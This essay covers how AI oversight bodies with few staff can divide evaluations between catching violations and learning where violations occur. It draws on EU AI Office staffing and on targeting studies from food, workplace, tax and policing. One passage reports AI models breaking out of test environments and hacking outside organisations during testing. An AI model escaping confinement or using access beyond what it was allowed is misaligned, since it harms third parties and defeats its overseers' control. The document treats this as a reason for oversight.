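# Dividing scarce AI evaluation capacity between learning and enforcement

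## What AI evaluations are for and how few can be done

An AI evaluation is a costly examination of an AI system, or of the company that developed it, to find out whether the system is dangerous or breaks a rule. Developers evaluate their own systems. Governments have also set up organisations to do this, because a developer has reasons to think well of its product and other people bear much of the harm if the developer is mistaken. An oversight body is any public or independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, whether or not it can punish anyone. The European Commission's AI Office can fine companies, but the UK AI Security Institute cannot. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

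An oversight body is usually small compared with the industry it oversees, and a thorough evaluation takes a lot of staff time, so the body evaluates only some of the systems it is responsible for. Evaluations serve two purposes, catching violations and showing where violations are likely. Choosing well among targets (the systems and companies the body could evaluate) is hard because the best target for one purpose is often a poor target for the other.

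### What an evaluation involves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluations, which it calls audits, by what the evaluator examines. In a governance audit, the evaluator mostly reads the company's procedures for identifying risks, its emergency plans and its records of who is responsible for what. A security audit tests whether an outsider could steal the model or the company's data. Model audits examine the behaviour of the AI model itself and vary the most in cost.

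The least demanding kind of evaluation is benchmarking, in which the evaluator runs the model through a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers, largely by machine. In adversarial testing, which takes more work, specialists try to make the model do things it should not, such as give instructions for a cyberattack or help with a chemical weapon. In a more demanding version, they give the model extra software tools to see the most it can do, or examine its internal workings. Some evaluations take place outside the laboratory, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it.

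Even a benchmark takes more work than it might seem. Someone who understands both the model and the danger in question has to choose or write the tasks. Engineers then prepare the data and connect the testing software to the model. Someone must then judge the results, decide whether to test further, and write the report.

The evaluator also needs access. Most outsiders reach a model only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. This is enough to run many benchmarks but not to test for every danger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, welcomed draft EU rules that would let evaluators see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), inspect the infrastructure it runs on, and have whatever access the company gives its own employees. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*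 (McNeil, 2026), the Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation.

Evaluations that need this much access take longer to arrange. A successful adversarial test shows how to misuse the model, so the evaluator has to guard the results. It has to guard the test questions too, because training a model on them could make its test results unreliable. Stein and colleagues expect that people doing the most intrusive work on highly capable models will need security clearances, which would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

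Stein and colleagues assume that the most demanding model and security audits need up to a dozen auditors to collect the evidence on a single threat. A benchmark run would need far fewer. A unit of 36 people could form three teams of twelve. If each team spent two months on a threat (a duration chosen only for illustration) and nobody in the unit did anything else, the unit would complete roughly 18 threat examinations a year. McNeil reports that the Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If these count as four threats, 18 examinations would cover four or five models.

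### How many people there are

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the unit had 38 of the Office's 145 staff; a separate team of 34 handles regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The New York Times put the figure at about 40 in late September 2026, in an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*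 (Uuk, 2026). The differences between these counts don't affect what follows.

The AI Office may get more staff. McNeil describes it as expanding by 38 people, which would roughly double the safety unit if they all went there. Soares is more cautious, writing that the Commission has proposed the 38 posts and that they depend on the EU budget for 2027. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* similarly reports about 40 posts becoming available during 2027, shared between the safety and compliance units.

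Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on the letter. Christoph (2026) had already reported in May, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models. On the assumptions used above, 160 people could examine about 20 models a year for four threats each.

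The UK institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The German MEP Axel Voss, arguing for an AI Office of more than 200 people, said the UK institute had over 150 staff when only around 30 people in Brussels worked on implementing the AI Act. Both comparisons predate the EU's current recruitment and are now out of date, but they show that a single country could staff such a body several times faster than the EU did.

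Money alone does not remove the limit. Christoph judges that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Oversight bodies also compete for the same people, and Transformer found that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025. Stein and colleagues recommend that oversight bodies hand governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks to private firms, under public supervision. They would reserve tests that involve national security or need access to a model's internals for public bodies and the experts those bodies appoint. These tests also take the most staff.

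### How many would be enough

Stein and colleagues estimated the capacity a public body would need from nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one from the EU. The American regimes cover the certification of civil aircraft, the authorisation of radio devices, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the power grid, company accounts, financial securities, and medical software. The EU regime covers large online platforms. For each regime, they scaled the number of staff at the public body who work on audits to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024.

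They then compared the regimes on criticality and on how far a few firms dominate the market. Criticality is their term for a combination of how uncertain the risks are, how badly third parties could suffer, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Where criticality and market concentration are both high, as in nuclear cybersecurity, the public body tends to do the auditing itself and employ more people for it. Where both are low, as with radio devices, private auditors do most of the work and the public body checks the auditors. Advanced AI has few large developers, and its risks, in their view, are uncertain and possibly severe. If that remains true, they conclude, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States will need hundreds of full-time auditing staff. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70%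 of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex medical products directly.

The estimate deserves only modest confidence, and the paper itself calls it a first, simplistic one. The paper did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works well, so its method treats the present size of existing agencies as roughly right. Scaling by revenue is also questionable, because an industry's revenue can double while the number of models that need examining stays the same, and the reverse can happen too. The 2024 revenue figure is also out of date. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude, which is hundreds. A unit of about 40 falls well short of that, and even the 160 that the critics ask for is at the low end.

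Evaluation capacity will stay scarce for years under any of these plans, so the choice of targets matters. AI Founders expects the AI Office to enforce selectively and in response to complaints while the unit stays this small, so a company would have more to fear from being reported than from a random check.

### Enforcement and learning

Enforcement means using evaluations to find, stop and deter violations. Deterrence happens without an evaluation, when a company complies because it expects that the oversight body may evaluate and punish it. Learning means using evaluations to find out how common violations are and where they occur, so that the body makes better choices later.

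One evaluation can serve both learning and enforcement. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a flaw in third-party software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Suppose an oversight body had responded by evaluating how OpenAI confines models during testing. It might have found safeguards missing and made the company add them, which is enforcement. (It is unclear whether the lapse would have counted as a violation in the EU, because the AI Act, as Uuk notes, generally exempts testing before a model's release.) The same staff would also have learned, in the same weeks, how the confinement failed and which weaknesses to look for at other developers.

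The two aims conflict when the body chooses its next evaluation. It could return to OpenAI to check the repairs, where it has good reason to expect that something is still wrong, or it could examine a developer that nobody suspects. McNeil reports that on 31 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. A week earlier, a body that evaluated only developers with known incidents would have had no reason to look at Anthropic's test environments, yet an evaluation there might have shown that the problem was wider than one company. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, but an oversight body cannot count on developers to do so.

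Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that have pressed the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, and suggested starting with cyber risks. But she also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control merely because there has been no visible "warning shot". That warning is in effect a case for learning, because the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety in areas where few people have looked.

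### A running example

The following invented numbers illustrate the conflict. An oversight body is responsible for 200 AI systems and can do 20 evaluations a year. It has flagged 40 of the systems as risky using a risk score, which predicts how likely a system is to break the rules, and it knows from experience that 30% of such systems do. Another 120 are ordinary, with a violation rate of 5%. The last 40 are of a new type that the body has never evaluated. It thinks there is one chance in five that the new type has a violation rate of 60%, and four chances in five that the rate is 5%, the same as for ordinary systems.

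| Group | Systems | Violation rate | Average number in violation | Average number found if all 20 evaluations go to this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 40 | 30% | 12 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 120 | 5% | 6 | 1 |
| New type, if bad (chance 1/5) | 40 | 60% | 24 | 12 |
| New type, if not (chance 4/5) | 40 | 5% | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over the two possibilities, a system of the new type has a 16% chance of being in violation (1/5 × 60% + 4/5 × 5%). Twenty evaluations of the new type would find 3.2 violations on average, against 6 among the flagged systems. A body that wants to find the most violations this year should therefore spend all 20 on the flagged group. It will then learn nothing about the new type, so the same calculation will lead it to make the same choice every year. If the new type is bad, 24 of its systems are in violation and never evaluated, and the body finds an average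 of 6 violations a year when it could find 12.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about each only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best so far is called exploitation, and playing another to learn more about its payout is called exploration. A gambler who explores gives up some expected winnings now in the hope of larger winnings later. In the example, the flagged and ordinary groups are like machines with known payouts, and the new type is like a machine with an unknown payout. All 40 systems of the new type share the same unknown rate, so evaluating any one of them also provides evidence about the other 39.

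An oversight body may want to know the prevalence of violations, which the gambler does not need. Prevalence is the share of all targets that are in violation, including those that nobody has evaluated. In the example, it is 21% on average if the new type is bad (42 systems of 200) and 10% if it is not (20 of 200). The body cannot work out prevalence from its results in the flagged group, because it finds violations in 30% of its evaluations there in both cases.

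To estimate prevalence, the body needs to know each target's selection probability, the chance that it will evaluate that target. If it draws 20 of the 200 systems at random, every system has a selection probability of one in ten. Multiplying the number of violations it finds by ten then gives an unbiased estimate of the total, meaning one that is right on average over repeated draws. Any single draw can be far off. With a prevalence of 10%, the body would find no violations in roughly one year in eight. It would also catch fewer offenders, an average of 2.4 a year instead of 6. If it instead picks 20 of the flagged systems at random, each of those has a selection probability of one half and every other system has a probability of zero, so the results can't be used to estimate violations among the other 160.

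The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every evaluation detects a violation if there is one, which is optimistic, since detection depends heavily on access and skill. The second is that when the body removes an offending system, its replacement is as likely to be in violation as the old one was. The rates in the table therefore stay constant from year to year, however many offenders the body catches, and the example leaves out deterrence. The example also suits a body that oversees many systems better than it suits the AI Office's work on the most capable models, which come from a small number of providers. The office might manage to visit each provider, and would then have to choose which threats to test for.

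## Evaluating the systems with the highest predicted risk

An oversight body that puts enforcement first evaluates the systems it considers most likely to be in violation. In the running example, it finds an average of 6 violations a year this way, compared with 2.4 if it chooses systems at random. Random selection provides statistics, but it leaves three or four more offending systems in use each year, and those systems harm people.

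The body would learn only a modest amount from random evaluations. If 10% of systems were in violation, an estimate from 20 random evaluations would typically be off by five or six percentage points, too much to reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%. By the time the body had several years of such samples, developers would have replaced many of the systems. Evaluating suspected offenders also shows how safeguards fail in practice. And if a likely offender caused harm after the body had passed it over for a randomly chosen system, the body would struggle to defend that choice. These arguments are strongest for a small body, which has more well-founded suspicions than evaluators, but they assume that the body can predict where the violations are.

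### From past results to a ranked list

*Risk-based regulation for all* (Ribas and Bermudez, 2022) describes risk-based inspection as taking account of both the probability that a target breaks the rules and the consequences if it does. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose one AI system has a 30% chance of a violation that would do one unit of harm, and another has a 5% chance of a violation that would do ten units. The expected harms are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second system ranks higher, even though its evaluators will probably find no violation.

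Chicago's food inspections show where the probability comes from. The city's health department inspects over 15,000 food establishments, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it began using a model that predicts which establishments an inspector will cite for a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food kept at the wrong temperature. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) analyzes the model using the data and code that the city published.

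The city started with the results of 17,075 routine inspections, 14.1% of which had found at least one critical violation. For each inspection it also had features, facts available before the inspector arrived: whether the previous visit had found a critical violation, how long ago that visit was, whether the place had an alcohol licence, how many burglaries had happened nearby, and which group of inspectors had come last time.

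It then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a weight. Fitting means finding the weights that make the past results most probable. A weight of *w* multiplies the odds of a violation (the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none) by e^*w*. A critical violation at the last inspection has a weight of 0.427, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The city can use the weights to compute the probability of a violation for every establishment due for inspection, then sort the list. The department's director of food protection draws up the schedule from these probabilities, along with other knowledge and practical constraints.

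Chicago's ranking doesn't account for how much harm a violation could cause. The model predicts whether an inspector will find any of 14 critical violations and treats them all alike.

### How much more a ranked list finds

In 2011, a year when people died in fires in illegally converted buildings, a New York City task force built a model that scored complaints about such conversions every week, using four factors associated with dangerous fires in the past. Joint teams from the fire and buildings departments visited the buildings with high scores within 48 hours. The Habitat Group's *Bloomberg Unveils New Approach to Target Illegal Conversions* (2011) reports that in a pilot, about 40% of the flagged buildings were illegal conversions that the occupants had to leave, compared with a citywide average of 3%.

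This result came from the field, not from an experiment, and the figures are from the mayor's office. The joint teams were also meant to gain entry more often than the buildings inspectors, who had been getting in about half the time. But better access could at most have doubled the share of visits that found something, and that share rose thirteenfold, so most of the increase is probably due to better choices of where to inspect.

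The model could rank only buildings that someone had complained about. In Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City*, the city's analytics chief pointed out that complaints clustered in lower Manhattan, while inspectors were far more likely to find illegal conversions in Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx. The success does not seem to have changed the buildings department much. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings’ Enforcement*, which looked at penalties from 2022 and 2023, found that the department relied almost exclusively on complaints. Its inspectors also gained entry less often than in 2011, only 29–34% of the time in the five years covered by CBS News' *Data reveals Department of Buildings' struggle to inspect illegally converted homes*.

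The well-known gain from Chicago's model comes from a simulation in which the city reordered 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 according to the model. Inspectors had actually found 141 of the 258 establishments with critical violations (55%) in the first month. With the model, they would have found 178 (69%), according to Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015). They would have reached offending establishments about seven days sooner on average, but the standard deviation was 25 days, and they would have reached some later. The model finds no additional violations in this simulation, because inspectors visit every establishment either way. An AI oversight body that can reach only a tenth of its targets has more to gain or lose from the ranking, because the systems at the bottom are not evaluated at all.

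It is unclear whether Chicago's gain appeared in practice. The simulation assumes that an establishment in violation on one day would have been in violation on any other day in those two months, but Kannan and colleagues found that temperature violations are more frequent in summer. They also compared results from before and after the model's introduction. If inspectors were catching hazards earlier, they should have found fewer during the separate inspections that follow complaints, but they found more. This doesn't prove the model failed, since inspectors may have become stricter or the mix of restaurants may have changed.

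Another of their findings matters more for AI. The model gave its heaviest weights to which group of inspectors had last visited an establishment. One group had cited critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and another in 2.4%. A previous visit from the first group multiplied an establishment's predicted odds of a critical violation by 4.7, far more than a critical violation at that visit did. The model put all 99 establishments that this group had last visited among the first 234 inspections of the test period. The feature had predictive value, since 43 of the 99 received a citation. But if the group was strict and tended to return to the same places, the model had partly learned which inspectors write citations rather than which establishments serve dangerous food. AI evaluators also differ in skill and access, so a score fitted to their past results could have the same flaw, as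 well as others that arise because somebody chose which targets to examine.

A simulated gain from tax collection is larger. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the returns and audits of Italian sole proprietors to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an equal number picked by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate is calculated from past records, and tax offices have far more of these than any AI oversight body.

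### Inspectors' own judgement

Under an enforcement-first approach, inspectors can pick targets from experience instead of using a formula, and some of the best evidence for targeting comes from inspectors who did so.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of industrial plants (960, according to J-PAL's summary of the same name). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants that received them improved their compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own choices did, because the regulator was already concentrating on those plants. It visited half of all plants less than once a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest could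 get ten visits, so the extra inspections went largely to plants it had some reason to leave alone.

Duflo and colleagues measured the weak effect of the extra inspections in an experiment. They then fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the experiment and simulated other policies. In the simulation, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, which is fairly close to the ratio of two and a half in the running example.

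This seems to be the strongest piece of evidence for putting enforcement first. How far it applies to AI depends on whether an oversight body's staff can identify the worst offenders as well as Gujarat's inspectors could. Those inspectors were dealing with a familiar kind of problem and could return to a suspect plant many times a year, yet Duflo and colleagues still judged that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

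Senegal has directly compared audit selection by tax inspectors with selection by a formula. Inspectors had always picked the firms they audited, but from 2018 a formula picked about half of the audits in participating tax centres. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the formula used discrepancies between a firm's tax declarations and records from customs, public purchasers or trading partners, as well as figures out of line with those of similar firms. It then ranked firms within comparable groups. For audits done from the office, each inspector picked 45% of the cases, the formula picked 45%, and a random draw supplied the rest.

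Inspectors did better than the algorithm at choosing audits. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits picked by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The size of the gap is uncertain, but the algorithm does not come out ahead overall in any version of the analysis. Another version of the paper gives 89% instead of 47%, and in the 2022 analysis the payments that inspectors demanded did not differ significantly between the two methods. The 47% figure is the best supported because the World Bank's analysts have rerun the code supplied for it in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026).

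The result reflects both how well the cases were chosen and how hard inspectors worked on them. Inspectors carried out all the audits, including those the formula picked, and may have worked harder on the cases they chose themselves. The 2022 analysis found that audits chosen by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors when the taxpayer appeared in the records of customs or other third parties, but less likely otherwise. Only around 28% of taxpayers appeared in such records. Bachas and colleagues used a simple formula rather than machine learning partly because they had few past audit results. They later estimated that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

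In the same country, algorithms can do better than officials at a different task, valuing property for tax. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that algorithms were significantly more accurate and fairer than officials at this task in Dakar, Senegal's capital. A census can record much of what makes a house valuable, and assessors can supply a benchmark value to check the algorithm's estimate against. Tax evasion is harder to predict because firms hide it. Developers may hide violations in AI systems, or not know about them, so predicting violations is probably more like predicting tax evasion than valuing houses.

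An official's knowledge of a company can also be useful after a violation is discovered. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied how California's water boards penalised wastewater plants between 2000 and 2014. Penalties for similar violations varied widely. In their model, most of the variation came from differences in plants' compliance costs, and relatively little from officials' preferences. They simulated charging a fixed sum per violation and found that total penalties would have to be 10% higher to achieve the same compliance. A single penalty schedule for all plants would reduce violations by about 6% on average but increase them at plants that pose a high threat to water quality.

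These gains all come from simulations, and they concern how to punish plants rather than which plants to inspect (95% of the recorded violations came from the plants' own reports). They are relevant to targeting because the boards seem to have known something about how each plant would respond to pressure, and a score that predicts violations does not include that information.

### The highest risk and the largest effect

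A risk score predicts how much harm a target will do if nobody intervenes, but an oversight body might care more about how much harm an evaluation would prevent. If Y(0) is the harm expected without an evaluation and Y(1) is the harm expected with one, risk targeting picks the targets with the largest Y(0). The alternative is to pick those with the largest difference, Y(0) − Y(1), which statisticians call the treatment effect. For example, if an inspection would reduce expected injuries from 20 to 19 at one factory and from 8 to 4 at another, the first factory has the higher risk, but inspecting the second would prevent more injuries.

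The distinction can reverse the choice in the running example, where evaluators find an average of 6 violations in the flagged systems and 3.2 in the new type. If developers of the flagged systems corrected fewer than about half of the violations found, while developers of the new type corrected all of them, evaluating the new type would be better for enforcement alone, even in the first year.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made it possible to measure the difference, more or less by accident. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and put those with the highest injury rates on a list for inspection. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so software picked some at random for inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the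 workplaces that were picked with those that were not, since the two groups differed only by chance. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, and the software had assigned about 7,000 of them to inspection.

They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Their preplanned analysis gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, puts it at 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, or 4%, over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100, so the result just misses the usual standard for significance. The longer period explains part of the gap between the estimates, and correcting for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later probably explains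 another part. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published figure suggests.

Johnson and colleagues then simulated other rules for choosing which workplaces to inspect. They split the lottery sample in half and trained two models on one half, one to predict injuries without an inspection and the other to predict the effect of an inspection. They applied both models to the other half and identified the workplaces that each rule would have picked. Among those, they compared injuries at workplaces the lottery had assigned to inspection with injuries at the rest. They repeated this 250 times with different splits. The lottery makes the comparison fair within any group that the models select.

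In the simulation in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections had the largest predicted effect. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade, with up to 16,000 fewer injured workers. The benefits were similar when Johnson and colleagues trained the models only on earlier lists and applied them to later ones, as OSHA would have had to do. However, no inspector followed either rule in the study. The simulation also leaves out deterrence, because it assumes that uninspected workplaces behave as before, though Johnson and colleagues found no sign of deterrence in this programme.

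Choosing workplaces by predicted risk alone did almost as well as choosing them by the estimated treatment effect of an inspection. If an inspection prevents a roughly fixed share of injuries, it prevents the most at workplaces that would otherwise have the most. OSHA's own rule relied on injury rates from two years earlier, so it often sent inspectors to workplaces that were no longer dangerous. Much of the simulated gain came from predicting current danger better.

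That would be convenient for an AI oversight body, since risk is easier to estimate than treatment effects. An agency can compare predicted injuries with the injuries that follow, but it can't observe the effect of inspecting a single workplace, because it can't see what would have happened there both with and without the inspection. Estimating effects takes something like OSHA's lottery, which an agency that always worked down its list from the top would never have held. Lacoste and Farooq (2025) propose extending the approach to taxes in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*. They would choose audits in Pakistan by the revenue each recovers immediately, its effect on later tax payments, and its cost.

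Predicted risk is probably a worse proxy for an evaluation's effect with AI than it was with workplace injuries. One developer may fix a dangerous flaw within days of an evaluation, another may contest the finding for a year, and a third may already be fixing the flaw. Evaluating the third developer's system would change little, even if its predicted risk is high.

### What AI lacks for this method

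Risk scoring needs past cases, and AI oversight bodies have very few. Chicago trained its model on about 2,400 inspections that had found a critical violation. The body in the running example finds 6 violations a year, so it would need 400 years to collect as many. A real unit the size of the AI Office's might do even fewer evaluations, examining only four or five models a year. Senegal's tax authority had declarations from thousands of firms but too few audit results to make much use of machine learning.

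The cases also come from few companies. Systems from one developer share staff, methods and safeguards, so ten results from one developer provide less information than one result from each of ten. With only five or six developers in the data, a model cannot separate the effect of, say, a company's size from the effects of its other characteristics, so the model's scores would amount to opinions about each developer.

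New York's task force could look back at real fires to see what had preceded them. Nobody can do that for harms that have never occurred, such as a loss of control over an AI system that leads to mass casualties, or an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped to design. Rare events are hard to predict even with plenty of data. Among roughly 50,000 routine inspections in Chicago, Kannan and colleagues counted only eight citations for failing to keep infected staff away from food, too few to predict on their own. An oversight body can still multiply probability by harm for an unprecedented danger, but both numbers will be expert guesses.

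OSHA also had the advantage of a survey that recorded injuries at workplaces whether or not an inspector had been there, so researchers could check predictions for places nobody had inspected. But an AI system may break a rule for years without any visible injury, and often only an evaluation will reveal the violation. Incident reports fill part of this gap, but only for failures that somebody notices and reports.

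For now, an AI oversight body that puts enforcement first will have to rely mainly on its staff's judgement, perhaps with a short written list of warning signs for consistency. The evidence from Gujarat and Senegal is encouraging about judgement, but inspectors there were choosing among kinds of offence that their agencies had dealt with for years. Even the 30% violation rate among flagged systems in the running example would take time to establish. If 20 evaluations in the first year found 6 violations, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 12% to 54%. At the bottom of that range, the violation rate among flagged systems would be lower than the new type's 16%.

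## How past choices of target distort what the regulator knows

More evaluations of flagged systems would narrow that interval. After three years, the body in the running example would have 60 results, about 18 of them violations, and would know the violation rate among flagged systems to within about 12 percentage points. But it would still have no results for the new type, so its records would contain no violations by those systems, however many were breaking the rules.

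### The selective labels problem

The gap exists because the regulator has results only for the systems it chose to evaluate. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether a system broke a rule, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

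In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans, where he wanted to know whether a model would choose borrowers better than the loan officers did. He could look up whether the borrowers the model would have refused had repaid, but there were no repayment records for applicants the model would have accepted and the officers had turned down. An oversight body can likewise check whether its risk score was too high for the systems it evaluated, but not whether the score was too low for the systems it did not evaluate. The score can therefore do very well in tests on past results and still be badly wrong about most of the industry.

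Without further assumptions, the body can give only a range for the overall violation rate when it has never evaluated some of the systems. Suppose it knows that 12 of the 40 flagged systems are in violation and has no information about the other 160. The share of all 200 systems in violation could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 160 all comply, to 86%, if none do. Evaluating the flagged systems again would not narrow this range.

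*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that would allow a precise estimate. The first is that selection depends only on recorded features, and the second is that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. A body that evaluates only flagged systems breaks the second assumption by design. It probably breaks the first too, because evaluators act on things they never write down. Suppose ten systems look identical in the records, but staff have heard concerns about three of them and evaluate only those. If two of the three are in violation, a model trained on the records will estimate a violation rate of two in three for such systems, when the true rate could be as low as two in ten.

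AI developers face a version of this problem with their own products. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines a rule for releasing a change without a trial on users if it scores well enough in automated tests. Developers can't tell from the changes released this way whether the rule is sound, because nobody measured their effect on users. To check the rule, the paper proposes running the trial anyway on a random fraction of these changes.

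### How the error reinforces itself

The gap sustains itself when the body uses its results to choose the next targets. In the first year, the body scores all 200 systems, and the flagged ones score highest. It evaluates 20 of those and records about 6 violations. It then retrains its model on the enlarged records, in which every violation comes from a flagged system, and the new scores rank the same kind of system highest again. By the end of the third year, the 18 recorded violations look like strong support for the ranking, but the body has never compared the flagged systems with the new type.

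Most research on such loops concerns predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to suggest where to send patrols. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use in a way that didn't depend on where police had looked, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

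Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the police records to see where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. This result showed only that the software reproduced bias already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then predicted with steadily increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it already targeted.

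The 20% was an assumption, and the drug-use estimates place people where they live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. The second weakness doesn't affect the feedback loop. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that even representative data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm began directing patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to show why. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls marked A or B, which stand for the crimes recorded so far. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits the area marked on it. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball with the same mark to the urn.

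If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer ought to end up dividing the visits equally, but A's share can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every share is equally likely. The officer will not learn from records kept this way that the two areas are alike, however long the record-keeping continues.

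If the crime rates differ at all, one area eventually gets all the attention. Let *x* be B's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. The next ball added will be a B with probability

xλ_B / (xλ_B + (1 − x)λ_A).

Whenever λ_B is larger than λ_A, this probability is larger than *x*, so B's share tends to rise until B receives nearly every visit. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, where B has only 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures for the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded incidents. The first area should have received 56.7% of the visits but ended up with all of them.

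An officer who only wants to find as many crimes as possible should go to B every day. But it would be a mistake to treat the urn as a measurement and conclude that A has almost no crime. Because the officer draws from the urn at random, A still gets an occasional visit, and in the long run the area with more crime gets most of the visits. A body that always evaluates the systems at the top of a ranked list can instead settle permanently on the group with fewer violations, as the body in the running example does if the new type is bad.

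Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discoveries from places the officer visits often. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the police should leave 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B out of the model's data. Alternatively, the police could keep every discovery and divide it by the probability of the visit, as the body in the running example would to estimate total violations from a random draw. In simulations with this correction, the urn settled near the true rates, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. But the correction works only if every area has some chance of a visit, so it could not help with the new type.

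A feedback loop doesn't require sophisticated software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers where past crimes cluster. Both methods developed bias through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, the opposite of Oakland, so its direction is hard to predict. An AI oversight body that relies on its staff's judgement can therefore also create a loop if the staff keep returning to where they have found violations before.

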